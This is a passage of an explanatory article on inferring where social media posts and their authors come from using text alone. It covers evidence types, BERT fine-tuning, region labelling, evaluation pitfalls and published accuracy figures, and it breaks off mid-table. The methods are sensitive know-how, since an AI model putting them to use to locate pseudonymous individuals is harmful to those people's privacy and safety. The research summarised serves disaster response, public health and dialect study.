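# Locating social media posts from their text: accuracy across languages and privacy risks

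## What it means to locate a post from its text

Text-based geolocation is the task of working out where a piece of writing comes from using its text. On social media, the target is usually a country, province or city, and the usual tool is now a transformer, a type of neural network for language. A text-only method uses the words of a post and none of its metadata, which is everything else the platform stores with it, including profile fields, time, IP address, contacts and any geotag. A geotag is a set of coordinates or a place label that a user or device attaches to a post.

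The invented post "Encore la ligne 13 bondée wallah, 40 min debout. À Casa le tram c'était jamais comme ça, safi j'achète un vélo" means "Line 13 packed again, I swear, 40 minutes on my feet. In Casa the tram was never like this, that's it, I'm buying a bike." A reader who knows the Paris metro will think of its crowded line 13. "Casa" is what Moroccans call Casablanca, which has trams, though the word also means "house" in Spanish and Italian. *Safi*, for "enough" or "that's it", is Moroccan Arabic. *Wallah* is weaker evidence, because plenty of young people in France say it whatever their background. The best guess is that the author is a Moroccan in Paris who used to live in Casablanca, but this could be wrong. Many French-speaking towns have a number 13 bus, and the author may be in Lyon, writing about last week's commute.

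### Four different questions

"Where is this post from?" can mean four things. The post location is where the author sent it from, probably Paris. The home location is where the author usually lives. That may also be Paris, since people rarely buy a bike for a weekend visit, but if the author is a student on a short exchange, it would still be Casablanca. The mentioned location is Casablanca, the only city the text names. The language variety, a form of a language used in a particular place or by a particular group, is French with Moroccan Arabic mixed in, and it would stay the same if the author moved to Montreal.

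*A Survey of Location Prediction on Twitter* (Zheng, Han and Sun, 2017) treated home, post and mentioned location as separate prediction problems, which researchers check against different kinds of labels. Language variety has its own literature in linguistics. In practice people conflate these questions, with some justification, because most people post close to home. For 83% of the users examined in *Text-Based Twitter User Geolocation Prediction* (Han, Cook and Baldwin, 2014), geotagged tweets lay on average within 50 km of the centre of the user's assigned city. A good guess at a user's home is therefore a passable guess at where they posted from. This shortcut fails for travellers and recent migrants, and in emergencies, when the place that matters may be one the user is only writing about.

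*Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) describes a shift in disaster research from inferring a tweet's origin to finding the places its text mentions. These place names can be ambiguous, since "Paris" may mean Paris, Texas. Even a correctly resolved name can mislead. Li (2026) points out in *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* that a post about a wildfire may name a town because people are fleeing it or because they are sheltering there.

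The language variety of a post may also not match the writer's location. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (Wong, 2026) studied New Zealand English on Reddit, where anyone anywhere can join a forum about New Zealand. The hours at which people were active helped identify non-local users, whose presence was often associated with more use of newer word forms. Wong found that the forums reflected New Zealand usage, but that the online communities did not correspond straightforwardly to established dialect communities. A forum's name is therefore weak evidence of where its members live, and does even less to show how they learned to write.

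### Three kinds of evidence in the words

Place names are the most precise evidence and the scarcest. Edwards, Corcoran and Jones (2025), in *A Hybrid Approach for Geo-Referencing Tweets*, found a detectable place name in only about 5% of tweets about British wildlife. For those tweets, they looked the name up in a gazetteer (a dictionary of places with coordinates) and used a language model's rough guess to choose between places with the same name. Half of the predictions were within 1.32 km of the true location (the median error). Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Twitter geolocations*, found a similar share, around 6%, in a worldwide sample of one week's tweets. Both figures are probably low because detection software makes mistakes on informal writing, such as classifying "Sunny Adlington" as a person in the wildlife data.

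Local topics and everyday local words are a second kind of evidence. *You Are Where You Tweet* (Cheng, Caverlee and Lee, 2010) mapped the word "rockets" across the United States and found a large peak near Houston, home to NASA and to a basketball team called the Rockets. Han and colleagues used the term "location-indicative words" for words that people use much more often in some places than in others. One of their examples, "tram", fits a limited set of cities, including Vienna, Melbourne and Prague. One such word is weak evidence, but several together can quickly reduce the number of likely places. Topics can mislead because people also write about events elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues noted that New Yorkers post about basketball games in Los Angeles and earthquakes in Haiti. A topic such as the playoffs also loses its value as evidence once the season ends.

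The remaining evidence is the choice of language, dialect and spelling. Posts in Indonesian come mostly from one part of the world, while posts in English come from all over it, and Han and colleagues found users much easier to place when their language is used in a small area. As examples of regional English, they cited *yinz*, a Pittsburgh plural of "you", and *hoagie*, a Philadelphia sandwich. Spelling can vary over even shorter distances. In *A Latent Variable Model for Geographic Lexical Variation* (2010), Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues found "cool" shortened to *koo* in Northern California and to *coo* in Southern California, though they called such findings merely suggestive.

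These kinds of evidence indicate different things. In the invented post, line 13 points to where the author is, "Casa" to a place the author remembers, and *safi* to where the author learned the language. A classifier that must return one region has to weigh all three, and it could easily put this post in Morocco.

The model of Edwards and colleagues located 32% of the wildlife tweets without a detected place name to within 15 km, and 51% to within 55 km. Those figures are high for posts about subjects such as jackdaws and bee stings, but they overstate how well topic and dialect alone can locate a post, because some of these tweets did name a place that the software had missed, such as Uttoxeter Quarry.

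### Why people want this, and why geotags are not enough

Disaster response is the most pressing use. Li describes a study of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California, in which researchers rated tweets by the damage they reported. They assigned the tweets to counties using coordinates when available and place names in the text otherwise. The map showed the worst damage near the epicentre, in Kern and Inyo counties, and the estimates settled within about 12 to 14 hours. Inspectors still have to check the damage in person, but they can use such a map to decide sooner where to start.

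Public health agencies care more about where people live. Another study in Li's guide classified some 29 million English-language tweets about vaccines, from August 2020 to April 2021, and averaged users' attitudes by state and county. The averages were associated with later vaccination rates, more strongly in counties with enough active users. This study located users by their profiles, which are metadata. Text-only prediction would matter for the many users who leave the location field blank or fill it with a joke. In the sample that Cheng and colleagues collected in 2009 and 2010, only 21% of profiles listed a location as specific as a city.

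Edwards and colleagues assembled 146,651 wildlife tweets with coordinates to help ecologists record where species occur. Ecologists need the location of the animal, but a birdwatcher who writes up the morning's sightings at home supplies the location of the home instead.

Dialect researchers mostly work in the other direction, starting from posts whose location they know and looking for the words that distinguish one area from others. In *Identifying regional dialects in online social media*, Eisenstein (2014) valued social media for its scale, because it provides informal writing by millions of people instead of interviews about a word list that the linguist chose beforehand. Guessed locations are hazardous in this work because a dialect map built on them is circular if the model placed authors by their dialect.

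Few posts carry geotags, which would make locating them easier. Cheng and colleagues found coordinates on fewer than 0.42% of tweets shortly after Twitter (now X) introduced the feature in 2009. For 2021, Kruspe and colleagues give inconsistent figures, reporting a place label or coordinates on about 0.06% of tweets in one passage and place labels on 0.5–2% in another. By any of these figures, well over 90% of tweets have no geotag.

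Part of the reason is that users had to switch precise location on themselves, as *Identifying Data Noises, User Biases, and System Errors in Geo-tagged Twitter Messages* (2017) records. *GeoGNN* (2026) attributes the low uptake to worries about privacy and safety. In June 2019 Twitter announced that it would remove precise geotagging from ordinary tweets because most people did not use it, though coarser place labels stayed, according to the University at Buffalo's *New paper on the removal of precise geotagging in tweets* (2020). Reddit never had geotags, and its users write under pseudonyms, as *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (2026) notes. The platforms can see IP addresses, but outsiders cannot get them through the public interfaces, so they have to rely on the text.

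People who geotag are also an unrepresentative sample of users. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (2019), which covers 20 million users, reports that fewer than 3% of Korean-language users geotagged, compared with more than 40% of Indonesian-language users. A training set built from geotagged posts will have the same imbalance.

### Counting words, 2010 to 2014

The early systems worked from word frequencies. Cheng and colleagues took 130,689 American users whose profiles named a city and counted, for each word, how its uses were spread over the cities. To place a new user they added up the evidence from all the words that the user had written:

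P(city | user's words) = Σ P(city | word) × P(word)

The method guessed the city with the highest total. This placed only 10% of test users within 100 miles of their true location, because most words are used wherever people live and so favour big cities. To find more local words, the researchers fitted a curve to each word, C × d^(−α), where d is the distance from the word's geographic centre, C is its frequency at that centre and α is how fast its use falls off with distance. They trained a classifier on these values to identify local words and discarded the rest, which were the majority. That alone raised the share within 100 miles from 10% to 50%, and smoothing the counts across neighbouring areas brought it to 51%. The method used only text, but it predicted a person's home rather than the location of a single post, and each test user had written more than 1,000 tweets.

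Eisenstein and colleagues addressed a different weakness: word choice depends on both topic and place, and the two are hard to separate. Their model used a set of topics, such as sport or small talk, and gave each region its own version of every topic, so that basketball could be associated with different team names in Boston and Los Angeles. Using one week of tweets by about 9,500 Americans, it reached a median error of 494 km, against 1,018 km for always guessing the average location. It identified the right state 24% of the time, while always guessing the most common state would have been right 27% of the time. The model was not built to pick states, but the comparison shows that an accuracy figure can mean little without a baseline.

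Han and colleagues compared ways of selecting location-indicative words for predicting locations among more than 3,000 cities worldwide. On English tweets, their best selection raised city accuracy from 8.1% to 12.6%. Adding each user's non-geotagged tweets raised it to 28.0%, mostly because they provided much more text. Accuracy reached 49.1% when they also used metadata, including the location that users declare in their profiles. Because metadata can make this much difference, mixing text-only results with results that use metadata can be misleading.

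All these systems combined many posts from each person. They also treated a text as a collection of separate words, so "casa" counted the same whether it was the Spanish word for "house" or a Moroccan's short name for Casablanca.

### What a transformer adds

A transformer processes each word in the context of the words around it. The best-known transformer in this field is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. BERT first splits a post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an unfamiliar spelling is broken into familiar pieces. It then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, with 768 entries in the basic version of BERT.

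The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes them in a step called attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant every other token in the post is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to blend the other tokens' vectors into that token's vector. The vector for "Casa" then includes information from "tram" and the French around it, so it differs from the vector for "casa" in a Spanish post about housework. After the last layer, one vector summarises the whole post, and a small extra layer turns it into a region or a pair of coordinates.

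The network's behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Pretraining sets them to useful values without any location labels. The developers hide some words in a huge body of text and adjust the weights until the network predicts the missing words well. For the multilingual version of BERT, they used Wikipedia in 104 languages. Filling the gap in "the tram in ___" requires some record of which cities appear near which words, so the weights already hold some geographic information before anyone supplies a geotag.

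Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, here posts with known locations. After each batch of posts, the training procedure compares the predicted locations with the true ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Lutsai and Lampert (2023), in *Predicting the Geolocation of Tweets Using transformer models on Customized Data*, describe the early layers as holding general patterns, such as the differences between languages, while the later layers learn to link particular words and phrases with locations. Because the model has already learned general patterns in pretraining, fine-tuning needs far fewer labelled posts than training from scratch.

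The wildlife tweets allow a direct comparison of methods that locate single posts from text alone. A model that used the frequencies of short character sequences had a median error of about 157 km on the test set. A fine-tuned BERT reduced this to 95 km, and RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on much more text, reduced it by roughly another 50 km. Extra pretraining on unlabelled wildlife tweets reduced the error by only a kilometre or two. The best combination of transformer and gazetteer had a median error of 36 km but a mean of 98 km, so a minority of its guesses were still far off. Lutsai and Lampert report a median below 30 km worldwide, but their models also used profile fields and other metadata.

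## Choosing the regions and labelling the posts

Anyone who fine-tunes a location model must first choose the places it can give as answers, then find posts whose correct location is already known. These choices can determine which of two models looks better.

### Dividing the map

A location is a pair of coordinates, so the most natural task for a model would be to predict two numbers. Researchers usually simplify this, as *Exploiting Text and Network Context for Geolocation of Social Media Users* (2015) explains, by cutting the map into regions and having the model choose one. Suppose the author of the invented post about line 13 sent it from the metro station Basilique de Saint-Denis, just north of Paris. The label depends on how the researcher cuts the map:

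| Division | Label of the post | A post that gets the same label | A nearer post that gets a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Marseille, 670 km away | Brussels, 255 km away |
| Province | Île-de-France | Fontainebleau, 65 km away | Chantilly, 30 km away |
| One-degree grid cell | 48–49° N, 2–3° E | Fontainebleau, 65 km away | Charles de Gaulle airport, Terminal 1, 16 km away |
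| k-means cluster | A number, such as 41 | Depends on the training posts | Depends on the training posts |
| Venue | The metro station | Only posts from the station | The café across the street |

Using countries as the classes gives the model plenty of examples of each, and the language of a post often identifies the country, but knowing only the country doesn't help an ambulance service. Provinces match the areas for which governments publish statistics, so a health agency can compare the predictions with its vaccination figures, but provincial borders may divide a metropolitan area. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of 527 million Reddit posts, estimates where users live from their words, the forums they use and the hours at which they post. New Jersey's share of the users placed in a state was less than half its share of the population, and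 other populous states that share a metropolitan area with a neighbour were also underrepresented. Regions larger than a province can also be poorly defined. According to *Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024), people in Japan group the prefectures into anywhere from seven to thirteen regions, none of them official.

A grid works anywhere and needs no list of places. However, *On the Accuracy of Hyper-local Geotagging of Social Media Content* (2014) points out that fixed cells do not fit the varying shapes and sizes of real regions. Small cells also make the number of classes very large. The Japanese study used the country's official statistical grid and found posts in 293,444 cells. A classifier with that many classes would need an enormous training set.

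K-means derives the regions from the training posts, starting with a chosen number of centres, k. It assigns each post to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its posts, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Regions tend to be smaller where there are more posts. But they have no names and can straddle borders. A cluster around Lille, for example, might well take in Kortrijk in Belgium, where people speak Dutch. Two teams that run k-means on different collections will also get different regions, so their scores are hard to compare. A k-d tree also aims for smaller regions in crowded areas. It splits the map so that half of the users fall on each side, and keeps splitting until every cell holds about the same number of users.

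*PIGEON* (2023), a system that locates photographs rather than text, combines borders with clusters. It starts from official boundaries, never merges areas across a national border, and subdivides areas where the training data form clusters.

Venues are the most precise labels, but a single city can have hundreds of thousands of them. Lutsai and Lampert considered so many labels impractical and had their model predict coordinates instead.

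Mourad, Scholer and colleagues (2019) show in *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation* how the choice of regions can distort a comparison between models. If a grid-based model places a user in the cell next to the correct one, it is marked wrong even when both cells are in the same city, while a city-based model that names the city is marked right. To compare models fairly, they converted every answer to coordinates and used one tool to look up the city and country. The ranking still depended on whether they measured accuracy by city or by country. On English tweets from 2014, a linear classifier named the right city for 14.5% of users, against 12.8% for a model with k-d tree cells. For countries, the k-d tree model was right for 61.5% of users and the linear classifier for 44.6%, which is worse than always guessing the most common country (52.3%).

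A builder can also use several levels at once. ISAAC's model first classifies a user as American or not, then assigns a state or a world region. It assigns a state only if that state's score is at least 0.05 above the runner-up's, and otherwise labels the user "United States". Users with fewer than ten usable posts get no location. About 1.7 million of the 30 million authors were assigned a state.

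### Where the true labels come from

Geotags come closest to recording the post location, though they are less reliable than they seem. Twitter had two kinds. Coordinates originally came from the phone's GPS, while users chose place labels from a list of places within about 200 metres. But Kruspe and colleagues found that even before the 2019 change, most tweets with coordinates were cross-posts from Instagram, which lets users pick a place anywhere in the world. If someone in Leeds posts last summer's pictures of Crete and tags them there, the geotag records the mentioned location rather than the post location.

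These tweets are also unusually easy to place. In August 2021, Kruspe and colleagues' software detected place names in 79% of tweets with coordinates, compared with 32% of those with a place label and 6% of all tweets. A model tested on tweets with coordinates therefore has far more place names to work with than it would in ordinary posts. *Comparing Geospatiality of Topics between Geotag- and Geoparsing-based Geolocations* (Mast, Lemoine-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared tweets by the same Nigerian users in the same weeks and found almost no gap: 12.5% of the geotagged tweets named a place, as did 11.2% of the others. The study excluded tweets sent through other apps, such as Instagram, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Topic still mattered, since tweets about international politics often named places but were slightly less likely to carry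 a geotag than tweets on miscellaneous subjects.

Geotags leave out the large majority of users, who never switch them on, and leave out more speakers of some languages than of others. The free-text location field in a profile covers more people, but it misses those who leave it blank and does not show when a user is travelling. Entries are claims about home location, and some are jokes, such as "where the wild things are", an example from *Where on Earth Do Users Say They Are?* (Masis and O'Connor, 2024). In an earlier dataset cited in that paper, 40% of users had geotags within 10 km of the place they stated, 70% within 100 km and 85% within 1,000 km. Masis and O'Connor built software to match entries to real places and checked the results against geotags. Its best versions got the country right for 68% of entries, the province for 44% and the city for only 15%. A manual check suggested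 that better software would not improve the country and province figures much, because what people write in the field often does not match where they tweet.

Reddit has no geotags but many local forums, so Stillman and Kruspe (2024), in *Geolocation Extraction From Reddit Text Data*, labelled each post with the city of the forum where it appeared. They started with 181 forums for 126 American and German cities, including some about local food or music, and kept the 57 cities with more than 100 posts. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on about 114,500 posts from the last quarter of 2022 and tested it on about 45,400 posts from February 2023, using only titles and text. The model reached an F1 of 0.50 across the cities. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of a city's posts and is usually right when it names that city. When Stillman and Kruspe limited both training and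 testing to posts with a detected place name, F1 rose to 0.69.

Results varied widely between cities. When the model answered "Bakersfield" it was right 97% of the time, but it found only 32% of the posts from Bakersfield's forums. When it answered "Charlotte" it was right only a quarter of the time, and it may have used Charlotte as a default for posts without clues. In a separate test it told American posts from German ones with 98.2% accuracy, but 95% of the test posts were American, and it missed about a fifth of the German ones.

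A forum label records which city a post is about, which for residents is also their home city, so it does not quite answer any of the four location questions. A tourist who asks where to eat in Berlin gets the label "Berlin", and a Berliner who only posts about chess gets no label. Local forums also may not have their own ways of writing. Wong looked for differences in language between forums for different countries and between forums for New Zealand cities, and conventional text classifiers did poorly at both levels.

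Another option on Reddit is to use the locations people state themselves. For training data, ISAAC used answers to questions such as "where do you live?", and dropped posts with words like "moving", "born" or "trip". This gave a home location for 119,019 users, and a check by hand found 46 of 51 state labels correct. The method leaves out people who never say where they live, and they may also reveal the least in the rest of their writing.

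Some collections contain only posts in dialect. DiatopIt, for instance, consists of geotagged Italian tweets chosen for their regional language. It is meant for studying language variety, and it leaves out tweets in standard Italian. The label is still a geotag, so a tweet written in Neapolitan and sent from Milan is labelled Lombardy.

Metadata, such as a tweet's place label or the name of a Reddit forum, can be used to label posts, but the model must not see it at prediction time, or it can copy the answer. Lutsai and Lampert used Twitter's place descriptions as an extra input during training and withheld them during testing. Removing metadata may not be enough, because the text can also contain the statement that produced the label. When ISAAC's developers removed the names of cities, states and countries from the test users' posts, the share of users placed in the right state fell from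 75% to 48%. The lower figure is a better guide to accuracy for users who never say where they live, but neither figure is based on text alone, because both also depend on forum membership and posting hours.

### Which platforms researchers can still use

For years Twitter was the main source of labelled posts, but it dropped precise geotagging in 2019. By 2021, Kruspe and colleagues were advising researchers to stop treating coordinates as the author's position, because the remaining coordinates came from Instagram and marked the centre of a place the user had picked. The remaining city labels are enough for a city or country classifier.

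The loss of free access did more damage. Twitter began charging for its API, the interface through which outside software collects posts, on 9 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The following year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a transparency tool that many researchers used (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In April 2026 X, formerly Twitter, replaced its flat-rate plans of $200 and $5,000 with payment per use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*).

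The EU's Digital Services Act offers another route by requiring platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) calls this "not a perfect solution". In 2024 the European Commission objected that X banned eligible researchers from scraping public posts and that its API process left some with no choice but to pay disproportionate fees (quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog). The Commission has since added Reddit to the platforms under the Act's stricter rules, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* (Law360). In Britain, a taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

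Many researchers have moved to Reddit, Bluesky or Mastodon, or work with old tweets. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) used Bluesky because it is still publicly accessible, and gathered 4.3 million English posts from less than two weeks in August 2025. Bluesky is a poor substitute when comparing languages, because *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) found that over 80% of posts were in English. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) analysed more than 90 million Mastodon posts, but cites a finding that Threads, Bluesky and Mastodon are each used for news by 2% of people or fewer. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) combined Bluesky posts with Reddit archives from Pushshift, a project that copied Reddit in bulk. Wong also used Pushshift. According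 to ISAAC, the raw Reddit archives it drew on are no longer broadly distributed to the public. Mast and colleagues' 2025 study used tweets from 2015 to 2019.

### Errors that make a score too high

If the same author's posts are in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the author. For example, it can learn that a person who repeatedly complains about a certain landlord is in Leeds. When this happens, the score drops if researchers split the data by author instead of by post. Lutsai and Lampert removed all training users from their test data, and ISAAC's developers tested their model on 11,875 users who were not in its training data. Splitting by date, as Stillman and Kruspe did, does not solve the problem on its own, because a city forum's regulars may post in both periods. Duplicate posts can also inflate the score, and Mourad and colleagues deleted them.

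Automated accounts are an extreme case of repetition. Lutsai and Lampert found that bots, such as weather services and aircraft trackers, had posted up to 20% of the geotagged tweets in their archive. A weather bot that posts the same sentence from the same spot every day, changing only the temperature, is very easy to locate. Near-identical texts and a group of accounts with almost no error are therefore warning signs of bots. Lutsai and Lampert left bots in the training data but removed accounts that posted more than 20 times a day from the test data. A bot that posts every two hours would pass that limit. Filtering by app also helps. A recruitment service was one of the most common outside sources of tweets in Kruspe and colleagues' sample, and Mast and colleagues' restriction to Twitter's own apps would have excluded it.

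Visitors can be mislabelled as residents when the label is supposed to be a home location. According to *Exploiting Text and Network Context for Geolocation of Social Media Users*, two standard benchmarks treated the location of a user's first tweet as home. A tourist whose first tweet is about the Eiffel Tower, posted from Paris, is then labelled a Parisian, and a model that predicts Paris is wrongly credited with finding the user's home. An unusually high number of "residents" writing in foreign languages in tourist cities would be a sign of this error. Mourad and colleagues used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of a user's geotags. If seven of ten tweets come from one flat in Leeds and three from Tenerife, the median stays in Leeds, while the average would be out at sea. But their data held only about two tweets per user, and with one tweet from each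 place, no formula can determine which is home. Requiring more posts over a longer period is safer but excludes occasional users. Mast and colleagues went further and used only people whose geotags showed no move to another country.

Test accuracy can also be misleadingly high when the training and test posts come from the same weeks, because the model can rely on a storm or a concert that nobody will mention a month later. Its accuracy then falls on newer posts. Stillman and Kruspe left January 2023 out between their training and test periods for this reason, but results after a one-month gap are weak evidence of how a model will do after two years. The meanings of words also change, though more slowly than the news. On New Zealand forums, Wong traced "snapper" from a transport card back to the fish, and "chippy" from a potato chip to the nickname of a former prime minister. A model that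 had linked "snapper" with Wellington's buses could later place posts about fishing there by mistake. Only three of the 13 words and phrases that Wong followed changed meaning in the expected way, so much local vocabulary may be more stable. Developers can keep scoring the model on newly labelled posts and retrain it when accuracy drops.

Old benchmarks also shrink over time. Twitter's terms allowed researchers to share only tweet IDs, so each new team had to download the posts again and could not recover deleted ones. Mourad and colleagues report that one team in a 2016 competition was missing about 25% of the data. By 2017, another team had only 782,000 of the 1.4 million users in the same worldwide collection. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from rather different sets of people.

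## Training a transformer to predict location

A developer adds a small output layer to a pretrained transformer. This layer can return a region, a pair of coordinates or several weighted points on the map, and each type of output leads to different mistakes.

### From words to a region

BERT splits the invented post about line 13 into tokens and puts a special marker in front of them. The marker is not a word, so after the last layer its vector holds mostly information drawn from the other tokens through attention. Developers therefore use this vector as a summary of the post. In *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models*, Hofmann, Glavaš and colleagues (2022) feed it into a single layer that returns a probability for each of 75 regions produced by k-means clustering.

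For each region, that layer has 768 weights, one for every number in the summary vector. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the region's score. Scores can be any size, including negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Here s_k is the score of region k, and the sum runs over all the regions. Suppose a model with only three regions gives the post scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1:

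| Region | Score | e^score | Probability | Loss if this region is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Île-de-France (Paris) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Casablanca-Settat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (Lyon) | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 2.32 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct region. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

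If the author was in Paris, the loss is 0.42. The training procedure then works out how the loss would change if each score rose slightly. With softmax and cross-entropy, that rate of change is the region's probability, with one subtracted for the correct region, which gives −0.34 for Paris, 0.24 for Casablanca and 0.10 for Lyon. The procedure makes small adjustments to the weights in the output layer and all the layers below, so that the score for Paris goes up and the other two come down, Casablanca's by more than Lyon's. After many such posts, "ligne 13" next to "bondée" may outweigh "Casa".

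The probabilities add up to one even when a post contains only "good morning" or comes from Brussels, which is not on the list. To let the model return "unknown", a builder has to add a rule, such as ISAAC's minimum gap between the top two states. Cross-entropy also ignores distance. If a post came from Paris, a probability of 0.66 for Paris gives the same loss whether the rest goes to neighboring Normandy or to Casablanca.

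### From words to coordinates

A regression model takes distance into account. Its output layer returns two numbers, latitude and longitude, and the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true values. *HeLju@VarDial 2020* (Scherrer and Ljubešić, 2020) describes the first use of BERT for this task, in VarDial, an annual competition on closely related languages and dialects.

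Regression works poorly on posts that fit two distant places. "Qué calor en Valencia" ("so hot in Valencia") could come from Valencia in Spain or Valencia in Venezuela. If the training data contain equal numbers of such posts from each city, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is halfway between them, at about 25° N, 34° W, in the middle of the Atlantic. *Continuous Representation of Location for Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology* (Rahimi, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) gives the example of a user who mentions Norwalk, a city name in both California and Connecticut. A regression model would place that user in the middle of the United States.

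Training with absolute error instead of squared error helps a little. Absolute error is smallest at the median rather than the mean, so if 60% of the Valencia posts are Spanish, the best single answer is the Spanish city. When Scherrer and Ljubešić compared the two losses on tweets in Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, the median error averaged 43 km with absolute error and 56 km with squared error. The difference was much smaller on two sets of German-language posts. They had no explanation for the result, but the difference between a median and a mean could plausibly explain it. The model still predicts a single point, which cannot show that a post has a 40% chance of coming from Venezuela.

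A mixture of Gaussians can. A Gaussian on a map is a smooth hill of probability, highest at its centre and falling away in every direction. The network outputs several of them and adds them together:

p(y | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) · N(y | μ_k(x), C_k(x))

Here x is the post and y is any location. Hill k is centred at μ_k, and C_k describes its width and shape. The weights w_k come from a softmax, so they add up to one. The loss is minus the logarithm of p at the true location.

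For the Valencia post, the network can put one hill on each city. If the two hills have equal weights and each has a standard deviation of one degree, the loss is about 2.5 when the true location is at the centre of either city. The lowest loss possible with a single round hill is about 9.4, with the hill centred in the Atlantic and wide enough to reach both continents. Training therefore favours two hills. To give one answer, the model returns the centre of the hill with the largest weight, because averaging the centres would give a point in the ocean.

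Rahimi and colleagues tested this before transformers were used in the field. Using a dataset of 449,000 American users, they predicted home locations from word counts across all of each user's tweets. Plain regression placed 9% of test users within 161 km of their home location, and a mixture of Gaussians placed 29%. The share rose to 42% when all users had the same Gaussians and the text determined only the weights. That version resembles a classifier whose regions have gradual boundaries, but the best ordinary classifier in the comparison did better, at 50%.

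### A worldwide model, with and without profiles

Lutsai and Lampert applied the idea to single tweets from around the world. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on 2.7 million geotagged tweets from 2020 to 2022 and tested it on 300,000 more, in 63 languages. Their best model returns five points, each with a weight and a spread.

They varied the text that the model received. Some versions used only the tweet. Others added the author's profile: the username, display name, bio and self-declared location. A third source was Twitter's own description of the geotagged place, such as a city and country. In the best setup the model learned to locate these descriptions as a separate side task, with its own output layer, and did without them in testing. The results for the five-point models were:

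| Text used in training | Tweet alone: median error | Tweet alone: within 161 km | Tweet and profile: median error | Tweet and profile: within 161 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 176.5 km | 48.7% | 87.2 km | 64.9% |
| Tweet and profile | 172.9 km | 49.3% | 46.9 km | 76.4% |
| Tweet and profile, place description as a side task | 135.9 km | 51.5% | 29.4 km | 79.0% |
| Tweet, profile and place description joined together | 585.9 km | 41.2% | 37.7 km | 67.0% |

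The paper's headline figure, a median error below 30 km (third row), depends on the profile. Many users write their city in the location field, and for them the model only has to recognise a place name. The figure is useful to someone who wants to map as many tweets as possible, but it is a poor measure of how much the words of a post reveal. Without the profile, the same model's median error was 135.9 km. A model trained and tested on tweets alone had a median error of 176.5 km. The much lower errors that Lutsai and Lampert report for Britain, France and Canada also depend on profiles.

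The model in the last row was trained on strings that contained both the tweet and a place description, which revealed the location. It probably relied heavily on the description, and it did very badly on tweets alone.

Even the text-only errors are probably lower than they would be for ordinary tweets, because all the tweets had exact coordinates, and such tweets name places far more often than others. It is also unclear whether Lutsai and Lampert's limit on very active accounts applied to this test, since they write in one passage that the 300,000 tweets included bots. On the other hand, the error of a five-point model is the weighted average of all five points' distances from the true location. If a model puts 90% of the weight on the exact location and 10% on a point 2,000 km away, its error counts as 200 km, even though its top answer is right.

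The median also doesn't show how large the worst errors were. The text-only model's mean error was 1,547 km, almost nine times its median, so many of its guesses must have been in the wrong country or on the wrong continent.

Predicting five points instead of one barely helped. On tweets alone, a regression model with a single point had a median error of 140.3 km, against 135.9 km for the five-point model. The reason may be the loss function. Lutsai and Lampert did not use the logarithm of the whole mixture. They calculated a loss for each hill and added these up according to the weights:

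L = Σ_k w_k · (D_k² / 2c_k + log 2πc_k)

D_k is the distance from the centre of hill k to the true location, and c_k is the hill's variance. (They then averaged this with the weighted sum of the squared distances.) Every hill with any weight adds its own squared distance to this sum, whereas a true mixture loss gives a good score if just one hill is near the right place. For the Valencia post, the best position for every hill is therefore the same point in the Atlantic, and nothing pushes them apart. No more than two of the five hills received significant weight.

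They also set a minimum for the variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.4 degrees, or 44 km from north to south. Without a minimum, the loss can fall towards minus infinity as a hill becomes infinitely narrow, and training then rewards certainty more than accuracy. Removing the minimum increased the text-only median error from 135.9 km to 234.8 km.

Lutsai and Lampert reported that areas meant to contain the true location 95% of the time contained it for only 16% of tweets without profiles and 23% of tweets with them. Either the model was badly overconfident or the count is wrong. Anyone who wants to show users a margin of error based on the spread of the model's predictions would first need to check it on posts with known locations.

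### Regions or coordinates?

Lutsai and Lampert justified their choice of regression partly by citing a paper in which, they wrote, it had outperformed classification. Hofmann and colleagues cited the same paper when they chose classification with 75 regions. The paper is *Social Media Variety Geolocation with geoBERT* (Scherrer and Ljubešić, 2021), which compared the two approaches on three collections. One consisted of tweets from Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. The others came from Jodel, an app for anonymous local conversations, and covered German-speaking Switzerland and Germany with Austria. The median errors on the development data, which developers use to compare models before the final test, were:

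| Output | Balkan tweets | Swiss conversations | German and Austrian conversations |
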